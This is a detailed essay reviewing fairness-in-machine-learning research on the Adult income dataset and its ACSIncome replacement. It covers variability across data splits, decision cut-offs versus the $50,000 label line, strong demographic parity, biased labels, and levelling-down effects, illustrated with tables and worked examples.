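*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) found that fairness methods are sensitive to how researchers split the data into training and test sets. *FairPrep* (2019) attributes much of the variability in earlier studies to a failure to tune the models' settings.

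Tuning cannot remove all of the variation in the ratio on Adult. A 30% test set has about 4,400 women, and an ordinary classifier selects only about 7% of them. Random selection of the test set alone gives the ratio a standard deviation of nearly 0.02. In the 2018 experiment, Celis and colleagues observed a standard deviation of 0.03 for their unconstrained classifier. Sampling therefore explains part of the variation, and differences in training may explain the rest.

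To reduce the variation that comes from training, Huang and Vishnoi's *Stable and Fair Classification* (2019) added a penalty to three existing fairness methods that makes the classifier less sensitive to individual training records. The table gives the results with sex as the protected attribute at three strengths of the penalty, with the variation in the ratio in brackets.

| Method being stabilised | Measure | No penalty | 0.01 | 0.05 |
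|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zafar and colleagues | Accuracy | 84.4% | 84.0% | 83.6% |
| | Ratio | 0.331 (0.041) | 0.501 (0.011) | 0.469 (0.009) |
| Kamishima and co-authors | Accuracy | 85.0% | 84.8% | 83.5% |
| | Ratio | 0.266 (0.011) | 0.226 (0.011) | 0.128 (0.005) |
| Goel and co-authors | Accuracy | 85.0% | 84.5% | 83.9% |
| | Ratio | 0.275 (0.010) | 0.245 (0.004) | 0.234 (0.008) |

For the first method, a small penalty made the ratio much steadier and also raised it, while lowering accuracy by 0.4 points. For the second, the strongest penalty made the ratio steadier but halved it. A stable ratio is easier to reproduce but can still be consistently low, and none of these classifiers had a ratio close to 0.8 for sex. The table also confirms the finding of Lohaus and colleagues that a setting unrelated to fairness can change the ratio substantially.

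Data preparation affects the starting point. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of fairness methods, reports that even small differences in preparing and splitting the data can change results significantly. *FairPrep* reports that the choice of data-cleaning method can affect how well a fairness method works.

The studies of Adult used different features and reached different unconstrained accuracies. The network trained 100 times used 122 yes/no features and had an accuracy of 84.4%. Lohaus and colleagues used nine attributes and got 81% to 82%, and the 2020 noise experiment used 18 yes/no attributes and got 80%. The first classifier beats predicting "no" for everyone by about eight points, the second by five or six, and the third by four. A three-point loss would remove a little over a third of the first classifier's advantage and three quarters of the third's.

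Recent papers, such as those by Liu and colleagues and by Sakata and Fukuchi, average over repeated runs, which helps show whether a difference between two methods is more than luck. But every split of the complete records draws on the same 1,669 high-earning women, so the variation between splits tends to understate how much the results would change with a fresh sample from the population.

### What a paper should report

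The most useful addition to any trade-off curve would be each group's selection rate on the test data. A reader could use these two rates to calculate the ratio in either direction, the gap, and the effect of any slack. If a paper gives only the ratio and the gap, the reader can find the higher rate by dividing the gap by 1 minus the ratio. For example, a gap of 4 points and a ratio of 0.8 imply rates of 20% and 16%. This method is unreliable when the rates are nearly equal, because rounding can then change the answer severalfold.

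The constraint needs a full definition, including whether it compares groups with each other or with the overall rate, and whether the slack applies to a selection rate or to the ratio. If training constrains a proxy for the statistical rate, the measured rates need to be reported along with the limit used in training.

The accuracy loss also needs a fair baseline, an unconstrained model of the same kind, tuned with the same effort and tested on the same splits. Papers should report that model's accuracy alongside the accuracy of predicting "no" for everyone, and should list the attributes used and explain how incomplete records were handled. They should calculate the loss within each split before averaging, because an easy test set raises both accuracies but affects the difference between them less.

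Researchers should choose their settings on validation data and report every run, including those that miss the target. Keeping only classifiers that reach 0.8 on the test set favours those that do so by chance. With selection rates near 20%, a classifier whose true ratio is 0.78 would reach 0.8 on about one test set in four.

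## The decision cut-off and the $50,000 income line

Papers on Adult use the word "threshold" for both the decision cut-off, usually a score of 0.5, and the $50,000 income line that defines the labels. Moving the cut-off changes only the predictions, while moving the income line changes the labels, so the classifier has to learn a different task. Either move can change both the statistical rate and the accuracy lost by enforcing it.

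### One score, several ratios

Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and the women's average is half a standard deviation lower. Everyone faces the same cut-off.

| Men selected | Women selected | Statistical rate | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78.3% | 0.87 | 11.7 |
| 50% | 30.9% | 0.62 | 19.1 |
| 10% | 3.7% | 0.37 | 6.3 |

The same scores pass the 0.8 test at the lowest cut-off and fail it at the other two. They stop passing when the cut-off selects fewer than about 81% of men. The ratio falls as the cut-off rises because each increase removes a larger fraction of the remaining women than of the remaining men. The parity gap is widest at intermediate cut-offs and narrows towards both extremes, so a paper that reported only the gap would make the strictest cut-off look the fairest of the three. Converting the scores to a scale from 0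 to 1 would not change the table, since everyone would stay in the same order.

A constraint that holds at one cut-off can fail at another. Adding 0.35 standard deviations to every woman's score brings the ratio of women's to men's pass rates to the target of 0.8 when 20% of men pass. If the organisation raises the cut-off until 10% of men pass, 7.6% of women pass and the ratio drops to 0.76. If it lowers the cut-off until half the men pass, the ratio rises to 0.88, which exceeds the target and probably loses accuracy unnecessarily.

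*Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a smaller example with two groups of two people. One group has scores of 0.35 and 0.55, and the other has 0.45 and 0.65. A cut-off of 0.5 selects one person from each group, so the selection rates are equal. A cut-off of 0.6 selects only the person with 0.65, so the gap between the rates becomes 0.5 (the paper incorrectly gives 0.67) and the statistical rate falls from 1 to 0.

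Organisations sometimes move their cut-offs. Han and colleagues mention college admissions, where the numbers of places and applicants change from year to year. If men and women have separate cut-offs, an organisation can easily choose a new pair using the same scores. A classifier trained with the constraint may need retraining.

### Fairness at every cut-off

Another response is to give every group the same distribution of scores. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, call this "strong" demographic parity. If equal shares of men and women score above 0.3, above 0.5 and above every other value, the statistical rate is 1 at any cut-off that selects somebody.

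To measure how far a classifier is from this condition, they average the parity gap over all cut-offs between 0 and 1. They prove that for two groups this average equals the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average amount by which scores would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. Han and colleagues use the same quantity and call it ABCC, the area between the groups' cumulative curves.

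Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold*, adjust the scores after training. Take a woman who scores 0.40, higher than 90% of women, and a man who scores 0.79, higher than 90% of men. Full repair gives both of them the average of the two scores, weighted by the groups' sizes. With Adult's proportions, that is 0.66. Partial repair moves each score only some of the way:

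repaired score = (1 − r) × original score + r × fully repaired score

The strength of the repair, r, runs from 0 to 1. At r = 0.5, the woman gets 0.53 and the man about 0.73. The average parity gap shrinks in exact proportion to r, so r = 0.5 halves it, but no such formula gives the ratio at a particular cut-off.

Jiang and colleagues tested several methods on Adult with logistic regression and four groups: Black women, white women, Black men and white men. The table shows how far the four groups' selection rates were, on average, from the overall rate.

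| Method | Error at cut-off 0.5 | Distance at 0.5 (points) | Distance averaged over 100 cut-offs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2% | 10.3 | 10.7 |
| Shift each group's scores to equalise rates at 0.5 | 16.5% | 8.2 | 13.8 |
| Constrain rates at one cut-off in training | 20.5% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Strong parity, penalty in training | 19.9% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Same, without race or sex as inputs | 23.0% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
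| Strong parity, scores adjusted afterwards | 17.4% | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Something probably went wrong with the method in the second row, because shifting the scores should have made the rates nearly equal at 0.5 but barely reduced the distance. That row seems to show that a correction at one cut-off makes the others worse, but the third row is more believable. There, the disparity across all cut-offs was only a little larger than at the constrained one.

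Adjusting the scores afterwards made the four groups' rates almost equal everywhere and lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. This loss is within the two to four points estimated earlier for men and women near a ratio of 0.8. The version without race or sex as inputs was hardly better than predicting "no" for everyone, which has an error of about 24%.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues focused mainly on error rates. They repaired a support vector machine's scores for men and women in Adult. The difference in true positive rates, averaged over all cut-offs, fell from 6.5 to 1.4 points, and the largest difference at any cut-off fell from 11.4 to 4.2. Their measure of accuracy, AUC, fell only from 0.884 to 0.882. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen high earner scores above a randomly chosen low earner. When they targeted false positives as well, the average difference fell only from 3.5 to 3.2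 points. AUC doesn't measure how many predictions are wrong at a cut-off of 0.5, so these results can't be compared with the accuracy losses in other studies.

Han and colleagues trained neural networks on Adult's complete records, with ten random splits:

| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap at 0.5 (points) | Difference in average score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 85.5% | 21.8 | 25.9 |
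| Penalty on the difference in average scores | 85.0% | 15.6 | 1.3 |
| Adversarial training | 76.3% | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The penalty almost equalised the average scores and lost only half a point of accuracy, but it left most of the gap in decisions. Lohaus and colleagues found much the same for other proxies. In adversarial training, a second network tries to guess a person's sex from the score while the classifier learns to prevent it. Han and colleagues consider this the better method for demographic parity, but on Adult it was only about one point more accurate than predicting "no" for everyone.

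A small gap averaged over all cut-offs also does not guarantee a ratio of 0.8 at a strict cut-off, and the average includes cut-offs that nobody would use.

Strong parity is most useful when the cut-off is likely to move. If the cut-off will stay at 0.5 and the target is 0.8, requiring full equality at every cut-off is stricter than necessary. Strong parity is also harder to achieve when sex is not recorded. Generali Lince and colleagues warn that guessing each person's group and then applying that group's correction generally fails to equalise the distributions.

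### Moving the income line

Adult records only whether each person's income was above $50,000, so nobody can move the line using the original file. Ding and colleagues therefore rebuilt the dataset, with each person's income in dollars, from the survey they had identified as its source. They found Adult's columns among more than 400 survey variables and translated the survey's codes into Adult's. Their version has 49,531 records, slightly more than the original, probably because they could not match the survey weight that Becker had used in filtering.

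In 1994, $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of individual income overall, the 89th for women and the 88th for Black people. For men it was at about the 70th, since 30.4% of the men in Adult are above it. The usual prediction task is therefore to identify fairly well-paid men and very well-paid women.

Ding and colleagues moved the income line from $6,000 to about $70,000 and trained boosted decision trees at each step. They applied three methods for equalising selection rates: one that transforms the data before training, Agarwal and colleagues' reweighting game, and separate cut-offs for each group. Accuracy and disparity both changed substantially with the line. Equalising selection rates lowered accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. With the reweighting game, the difference in true positive rates grew steadily as the line rose. At high lines, there were too few positive labels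 to estimate differences in true positive rates precisely enough for a useful comparison of the methods.

They published these results as curves, but a rough calculation shows why the loss should be larger near the middle. If men's and women's incomes, on a suitable scale, followed bell curves with equal spread, the share of each group earning above $50,000 would imply averages about 0.72 standard deviations apart. The table places the income line at different points on those bell curves, and its last column gives the accuracy a perfect predictor would lose by raising its ratio to 0.8.

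| Income line | Men above | Women above | Ratio in the labels | Gap (points) | Accuracy lost at 0.8 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 55% | 0.69 | 25 | 3.0 |
| Near the median | 59% | 31% | 0.53 | 28 | 5.3 |
| $50,000 | 30.4% | 10.9% | 0.36 | 19.5 | 4.4 |
| High | 10% | 2.3% | 0.23 | 8 | 1.9 |

Lowering the line from $50,000 to the median raises the ratio, which looks like less disparity, but the gap and the accuracy loss both grow. Full equality, the goal of Ding and colleagues' methods, would reduce accuracy by about nine points at the median and 6.4 at $50,000. Real incomes won't follow these curves closely, especially at the low end, where part-time work matters, but the direction of the change agrees with the experiment.

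Ding and colleagues say that the $50,000 line in many cases "understates and misrepresents the broader picture". That is right about the accuracy loss. The estimate of two to four points lost on Adult applies only to the $50,000 line, and the loss would probably be larger for the same people with a line near $25,000. For the statistical rate of the labels, however, the $50,000 line probably makes men and women look less equal than a line at the median would.

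### ACSIncome and Folktables

Ding and colleagues' main contribution was a set of replacement datasets from the American Community Survey, a larger, mandatory Census Bureau survey sent to about 3.5 million households a year. Their software package, Folktables, downloads the records and builds five prediction tasks, covering income, public health insurance, moving house, employment and commuting time. Each task is available for all 50 states and Puerto Rico for every year from 2014 to 2018.

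The income task, ACSIncome, uses nearly the same filters as Adult and has 1,664,500 records for 2018.

| | Adult | ACSIncome |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1994 | 2018 |
| Records | 48,842 | 1,664,500 |
| Attributes | 14 | 10 |
| Income measured | Adjusted gross income | Total personal income |
| Share above $50,000 | 23.9% | 36.9% |
| Accuracy of predicting "no" for everyone | 76.1% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of logistic regression | 85% | 77.1% |

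Logistic regression beats the simplest prediction by 14 points of accuracy on ACSIncome and by about nine on Adult, so there is more accuracy to lose on ACSIncome. But Han and colleagues' adversarial training lost 3.4 points of accuracy on ACSIncome, compared with 9.2 on Adult. It reduced the gap between men and women to 0.3 points on both datasets, from 9.1 points on ACSIncome and 21.8 on Adult.

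ACSIncome also combines Adult's separate relationship categories for husbands and wives into one. A group-blind classifier therefore has less information about a person's sex on ACSIncome, so leaving out the sex column may reduce accuracy more there than on Adult.

Ding and colleagues also used the new data to compare places and years. These experiments measured the gap between white and Black people, so their figures do not apply directly to men and women. Setting a separate cut-off for each group to equalise selection rates lowered accuracy by less than one point in some states and by nearly five in others. A classifier that equalised selection rates in one state often failed to do so in another, where its accuracy and the gap could each be higher or lower.

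Results varied less over time. Classifiers trained on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate on each later year's data up to 2018, but the gap stayed almost constant, with or without a fairness method.

With separate cut-offs by race, a single national classifier was 79.2% accurate and separate state classifiers averaged 80.2%, with a gap between races below one point in both cases. Equalising lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points either way. The racial difference in true positive rates was 14.8 points in ACSIncome, which is newer and larger, compared with 11.5 in the rebuilt 1994 data.

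### How far researchers have switched

Adult was still a standard choice in 2025 and 2026. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) lists it as one of the two most used datasets in software fairness, with a count of 48, compared with 17 for a survey of medical spending. An earlier review, *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024), found it in 33 of 48 studies of models trained across separate data holders, and called it overused. *FairRF* (2026) tests a new method on Adult and four other datasets, but not ACSIncome. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses Adult and COMPAS for its main experiments, and gets Adult from Fairlearn, which also supplies ACSIncome.

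Other researchers have switched to Folktables or use it with Adult. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* relied mainly on the five Folktables tasks, and *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) also uses Folktables data for its fairness tests. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) includes both "Old Adult" and Folktables tasks because the older standard datasets have known problems. Liu and colleagues also reported results on both. These examples show partial adoption, but they are too few to estimate what share of new papers use ACSIncome.

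Switching datasets does not necessarily change the income line. Ding and colleagues kept $50,000 as the default so that ACSIncome could replace Adult, although by 2018 that income had fallen to about the 63rd percentile. According to Fairlearn's *acs income* page, the choice of line affects the measured disparity, and users can set their own. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025), which combines ACSIncome with the rebuilt version of Adult, instead sets the ACSIncome line at the median by default.

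### The case for keeping Adult, and the case against

Researchers still use Adult largely because it is small and comes with the main fairness packages. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025), which loads Adult through AI Fairness 360, describes its benchmark datasets as well established and needing no further cleaning.

The better argument for using Adult is that hundreds of papers have reported results on it, and a new method tested only on ACSIncome can't be compared with them unless someone reruns the older methods. Adult's faults are also well known, and the underlying survey was done more carefully than the data collection for some machine learning datasets.

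Results on Adult are less comparable across papers than the shared name suggests, because papers have used anything from nine attributes to 122 yes/no features. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) had to search papers, supplements and appendices to find out which version and attributes each study had used, across 280 uses of datasets. Rerunning an older method on Adult with the same data preparation therefore gives a better comparison than copying its accuracy from an old table.

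The main argument against Adult is that success on one dataset is weak evidence of success on others. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris et al., 2025) tested seven fairness methods, including those of Celis et al. and Agarwal et al., on 44 datasets. Combining the datasets with different protected attributes gave 136 cases, each with five random splits. The ranking of the methods varied considerably from case to case, and none was consistently best. Many results differed from those of an ordinary logistic regression by no more than 0.01 on the paper's measures.

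They also looked for features of the data that predicted how much each method would change the disparity in error rates. For all seven methods, one such feature was how easily the protected attribute can be inferred from the others. Adult may be unusual in this respect because of its relationship column, so a method that does well on Adult could do worse on data where sex is harder to infer.

ACSIncome fixes only some of these problems. Its data still come only from the United States, and predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 still doesn't closely match a real decision. A new study can reasonably include Adult for comparison with earlier work, provided it also tests on ACSIncome with the income line at both $50,000 and the median. Folktables users can change the line with a single setting.

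## Whether accuracy on these labels is the right measure of cost

Some researchers object to treating recorded labels as the truth when the data reflect discrimination, a problem that moving the income line would not solve. Applied to Adult, their argument is that the measured loss of two to four points overstates the real one:

1. Accuracy measures agreement with the incomes in the survey.
2. Those incomes partly reflect unequal pay and unequal opportunity.
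3. Some predictions that count as errors under the constraint would therefore be right in a fairer world.

The first statement is true by definition. The second is hard to deny for the United States in 1994, but Adult can't show how large the effect was. The 19.45-point gap between men and women reflects both unequal pay for similar work and differences in hours and occupation. Some of those differences come from unequal opportunity and some from choice, and the dataset has no column that separates the two.

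The conclusion also depends on which women the constraint selects. In the earlier example with λ = 0.1, the cut-off for women was a 35% chance of a high income. Suppose that a fraction f of the low-earning women at this cut-off would have a high income in a fairer world. The chance for women at the cut-off would then be 0.35 + 0.65f, which passes one half when f is about 0.23. For women with a 10% chance, f would have to be about 0.44. The argument is therefore most plausible for borderline women, whom a good method selects first. It does not apply to high-earning men whom the classifier rejects, unless a fairer world would have lowered their incomes.

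### Records of income and judgements of merit

Adult's labels record whether people earned over $50,000, so unfair pay doesn't make them wrong. If an employer paid a woman $40,000 for work worth $55,000, the label "not over $50,000" is correct, and predicting that she earned more is a mistake, whatever the cause of her low pay. A lender might care about her actual income, because she can't repay a loan with money she should have earned but didn't. By contrast, if a biased manager rejected a qualified applicant, a label of "unqualified" is wrong.

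Researchers use Adult as a stand-in for decisions about people, and hardly anyone trains on it to forecast incomes. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), for example, treats the records as job candidates. Its classifier advanced 12.8% of them, and it advanced women at 0.078 times the rate of men. If a high income stands in for being a good candidate, an underpaid woman's label is misleading about how good a candidate she is.

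This reply succeeds only for uses of that kind, and it requires an assumption about how merit is distributed between men and women, because Adult has no measure of merit. Zafar and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that biased labels still contain some information about the unbiased ones. If they contained none, there would be nothing to learn from the data.

### When the labels are wrong

An invented example shows how biased labels can make a real gain in accuracy look like a loss. Among 1,000 men and 500 women, 30% of each group are qualified. The labels wrongly mark 96 of the 150 qualified women as unqualified, so their statistical rate is 0.36, as in Adult. The attributes identify qualified people perfectly but don't reveal which women have the wrong label.

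| Training | Men selected | Women selected | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 300 | 0 | 96.4% | 90% |
| Equal selection rates required | 300 | 150 | 93.6% | 100% |

A classifier trained without the constraint rejects all the qualified women because most of them have negative labels. Adding the constraint lowers accuracy on those labels by 2.8 points but raises accuracy on actual qualifications by ten points.

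Wick, Panda and Tristan tested this idea in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), using simulations where they knew the true labels. They changed some labels to the protected group's disadvantage, with a probability they could vary, and trained classifiers on the result. Their main simulations assumed that true labels do not depend on group membership, which they call the "we're all equal" assumption. They measured fairness by the ratio of selection rates and accuracy by a weighted F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false positives.

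The fairer classifiers sometimes looked less accurate when scored against the biased labels, but they were more accurate than an ordinary classifier when scored against the true ones, and their advantage grew as the labels became more biased. Wick and colleagues found the same on COMPAS when they treated its recorded reoffending as the truth, sampled the data so that both groups had equal rates, and then added bias. When they left the groups' recorded rates unequal, enforcing equality at first lowered accuracy even against the "true" labels, and raised it only after they had added a lot of bias.

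The result depends heavily on the assumption of equality but does not follow automatically from it, since a random classifier also has equal selection rates. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2019, and its reviewers valued the ideas but were dissatisfied with the experiments. The simulations show that the measured trade-off can be an illusion, but not that it is one on Adult, which Wick and colleagues did not test.

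Suppose that in a fairer world, the share of women in Adult earning more than $50,000 rose from 10.9% to 30.4%, the same as the men's, while men's incomes stayed the same. About 22% of the women recorded as earning $50,000 or less would then earn more than that. A
predictor that matched the recorded labels perfectly could reach a ratio of 0.8 by also selecting low-earning women at random. This would still reduce its accuracy in the fairer world, because about 78% of the extra selections would be wrong.

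If the classifier could identify the additional women who would earn over $50,000 in a fairer world, it would gain accuracy once the share of women earning that much passed 17.6%, the midpoint between the 10.9% in the data and the 24.3% it has to select. Reaching 17.6% would close only about a third of the gap between women and men. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how well the other attributes identify these women and on how much of the gap is unjust.

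### Missing people and mislabelled people

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that a fairness constraint can undo bias in the training data under certain conditions. In their model, two groups have equal shares of truly positive people, and the best classifier for each group selects the same share and has the same error rate. The training data omit some members of the disadvantaged group at rates that depend on their true labels, give some of its positive members negative labels, or do both.

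Equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates, recovers the best classifier under both kinds of bias. The bias randomly affects people whose true label is positive, so the share of them that the best classifier selects stays the same, and the classifier still satisfies the constraint on the biased data. This result requires that the disadvantaged group not be too large and that the true labels not be too unpredictable. If the group is at most a third of the population, the best classifier's error rate only needs to be below 25%. Women are 33.2% of Adult, and good classifiers have an error rate of about 15%, so both conditions appear to hold. The result also assumes that the two groups have equal true rates, and nobody knows whether they do.

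Blum and Stangl conclude that equal selection rates do not work as well. In their example, half of each group is positive, but half of the disadvantaged group's positive members are missing from the data. Only a third of that group's remaining members are positive, so the best classifier selects half of one group and a third of the other. Equalizing the rates makes it select unqualified people.

The paper extends this conclusion to mislabelled data, but that appears to be wrong. A person with the wrong label is still in the dataset, so the best classifier still selects equal shares of both groups, as in the table above. A derivation from the paper's model with wrong labels alone shows that equal selection rates recover the best classifier under the same condition as equal opportunity does.

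Adult could have both problems. Becker's filters removed people without work or income, and if discrimination kept some capable women out of work, they are missing from the data. Equal selection rates would then overcorrect among the women who remain. Wick and colleagues saw this in simulations with a skewed training sample, where two fairness methods selected the protected group too often. A third method avoided the problem by equalising average predicted probabilities on a separate, unskewed sample of unlabelled data.

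The best correction for each kind of bias is still in dispute. Blum and Stangl prove that giving more weight to the disadvantaged group's positive records works for either kind of bias alone but can fail when both are present. *How to be fair?* (2024) concludes from the experiments of Wick and colleagues that reweighting corrects for a skewed sample but not for wrong labels. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the equal-opportunity result to any data distribution, provided that the most accurate classifier is already fair and would still be the most accurate after a small change in the data.

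Wrong labels do not affect the measured statistical rate, but they can make measures based on errors badly misleading. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports an experiment on dividing photographs into regions. As the researchers corrupted more labels, the measured performance gap between groups fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points while the true gap grew.

### Better information about one group

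Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, accept the labels as true and argue that the bias is in the attributes. For example, an exam may be worse at distinguishing qualified from unqualified people in a disadvantaged group. In their numerical example, half of each group is qualified, and qualified people in both groups score 4 on average. Unqualified people average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group. Scores are normally distributed around each average with a standard deviation of 1.

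The most accurate cut-off is 2 for the advantaged group, which misses 2.3% of its qualified people, and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group, which misses 6.7%. Lowering the second cut-off to 2 equalises these rates, but it raises the share of the disadvantaged group's unqualified members who are selected from 6.7% to 15.9%, and the group's overall error from 6.7% to 9.1%. If the exam worked equally well for both groups, so that unqualified people averaged 0 in both, a cut-off of 2 would be the most accurate for the disadvantaged group too, with an error of 2.3%.

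Dutta and colleagues prove that such "ideal distributions" always exist in their setting, so a classifier that loses accuracy on the given data is the best one for some other data. But they acknowledge that many ideal distributions can fit the same facts, and the proof doesn't show that any of them describes real people.

Dutta and colleagues suggest collecting more attributes, which helps if the new ones contain information about the label that the old ones lack. For Adult, years of work experience might be one such attribute. But their main concern is equal opportunity, which a perfect predictor satisfies. A perfect predictor on Adult misses a statistical rate target of 0.8, so better information cannot remove all of the accuracy loss from enforcing that target.

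### Why property taxes are different

Recent evidence against a trade-off comes from American property taxes. Local assessors estimate what each home would sell for, and owners pay tax in proportion. Assessors with little information tend to estimate values too close to the local average, so owners of cheap homes pay too much and owners of expensive homes too little. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, using records of 26 million sales.

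They gave simple valuation models more facts about each property. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. In a second test, they added neighbourhood data from the Census Bureau to the assessors' existing valuations. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229 of them.

This is consistent with the results on Adult because the two settings define fairness differently. A fair assessment is proportional to the real sale price, so a model that predicts every price correctly is perfectly fair, unlike a perfect predictor of Adult's labels. Smith and colleagues also improved weak models by adding data, while the studies on Adult add a constraint without changing the data. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used regression-based valuation models, so there was much room for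 improvement.

Even with property taxes, better accuracy can make the system less fair. Owners of expensive homes are more likely to appeal their assessments, so successful appeals correct real errors, but mostly for those owners.

### Equalising by selecting fewer men

Accuracy can also make a constraint look less harmful than it is. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to "levelling down", where a method reduces a disparity partly by making the better-off group worse off. They ran Fairlearn's introductory example on Adult, using the method of Agarwal and colleagues with a decision tree. Women's selection rate rose and men's fell.

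The method rejects borderline men because doing so loses little accuracy, as the theory of separate cut-offs predicts. Accuracy counts rejecting a high-earning man and selecting a low-earning woman as equal mistakes. But if selection is a benefit, the first mistake harms the man and the second helps the woman.

Rejecting a man does not by itself help any woman, and under a ratio constraint it can leave fewer women selected. Among 10,000 men and 5,000 women, a classifier that selects 25% of the men must select 1,000 women to reach a ratio of 0.8. A second classifier that selects 20% of the men needs to select only 800 women. It has the same ratio but selects 500 fewer men and 200 fewer women.

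Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum selection rate for every group instead. On Adult, they used this to raise the women's rate to match the men's without lowering the men's. Accuracy fell further than under ordinary parity, because the classifier had to select women who were less likely to have high incomes. They also tried raising the women's rate only to the level it reaches under ordinary parity, while keeping the men's rate unchanged. This was more accurate than ordinary parity but left the rates unequal.

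Mittelstadt and colleagues' objection to lowering one group's rate is strongest when there is no limit on how many people can benefit, as with an accurate medical diagnosis. If a university has 100 places, admitting more women means admitting fewer men, and they accept that lowering one group's rate can be justified in such cases. Adult doesn't specify a number of places, so an experiment on it can't show which situation applies.

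*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found that reweighting lowered the selection rate of whichever group had more positive labels. The rate fell by 1.5 points when that group was a minority but only 0.4 points when it was the majority, as men are in Adult.

One could forbid such harm. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) requires that no group have a higher error rate than it had before the fairness method. On Adult, that would rule out most ways of reaching 0.8, including selecting more women without selecting fewer men, because many of the added women have low incomes. A rule against lowering any group's selection rate would allow selecting more women in this way. Which rule protects women depends on whether a mistaken selection hurts them, as an unaffordable loan might, or gives them an opportunity.

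### Changing the order within a group

A group-blind classifier can also harm some of the women it is meant to help, such as the experienced women with short hair in Lipton and colleagues' simulated hiring data. Lipton and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in real data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at a large US university. Faculty had rated similar shares of the men and women as good enough to admit, and the applicants' other attributes were only weak clues to gender. To imitate past discrimination, they changed a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections, then trained a classifier with the group-blind method of Zafar and colleagues. In the test half of the data, this classifier rejected 43 students whom an ordinarily trained one accepted. Five were women, all with attributes more typical of male applicants.

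Five people out of about 4,500 is roughly a tenth of a percentage point, so even if all five rejections were mistakes, they would barely change accuracy. Accuracy also doesn't measure the grounds for a decision. If a classifier swaps one qualified woman for another because of her field of study, accuracy stays the same.

Such a rule can also influence what people do. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives the example of a group-blind admissions rule that favours human–computer interaction, which more women have chosen, over machine learning. Women would then have a reason to stay in fields where they are already well represented.

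On Adult, marital status could have a similar effect. Under the group-blind cut-offs calculated earlier, a wife with a 40% chance of a high income would be above her cut-off of 35%. An unmarried woman with the same chance would be below her cut-off of 45% if her job and hours didn't indicate her sex.

Separate cut-offs for men and women avoid this, because they keep everyone in the original order within each sex. One can also set them so that no woman loses a place she would otherwise have had. In Lipton and colleagues' test on Adult, an ordinary classifier had a ratio of 0.31 and 85% accuracy. The group-blind method had a ratio of 0.29, while separate cut-offs reached 0.53 at the same accuracy. However, US law forbids separate cut-offs for employment tests.

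### Matching the measure to the use

Accuracy on the recorded labels is the right measure for someone who wants to forecast incomes, and the loss of two to four points is real. A forecast of low income is still correct when the income is low for unfair reasons. The same applies to a lender to the extent that repayment depends on the borrower's income.

Accuracy on income labels is a poor measure of cost when allocating a job, a training place or some other benefit. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider equal selection rates suitable where past data are probably prejudiced and people disagree about what the right outcomes were. A decision-maker in that position needs to know how many men and women gained or lost a place and on what grounds, and has to state an assumption about what fair labels would look like. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025) does this for a model of hiring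 by calculating the cost of parity twice, once from the biased signals the employer sees and once from the candidates' true value.

The recorded labels are usually good enough for comparing algorithms, because every method is scored against the same ones. Comparing a three-point loss of accuracy with a two-point loss is a fair way to judge how well two methods solve the same problem, even if neither figure measures harm to anyone. The ranking could still change under fairer labels, since the method that matches biased labels most closely isn't necessarily the best at identifying the women those labels get wrong. Researchers could check this by treating Adult's labels as true, relabelling some high-earning women in the training data as low earners, and testing each method against the original labels.
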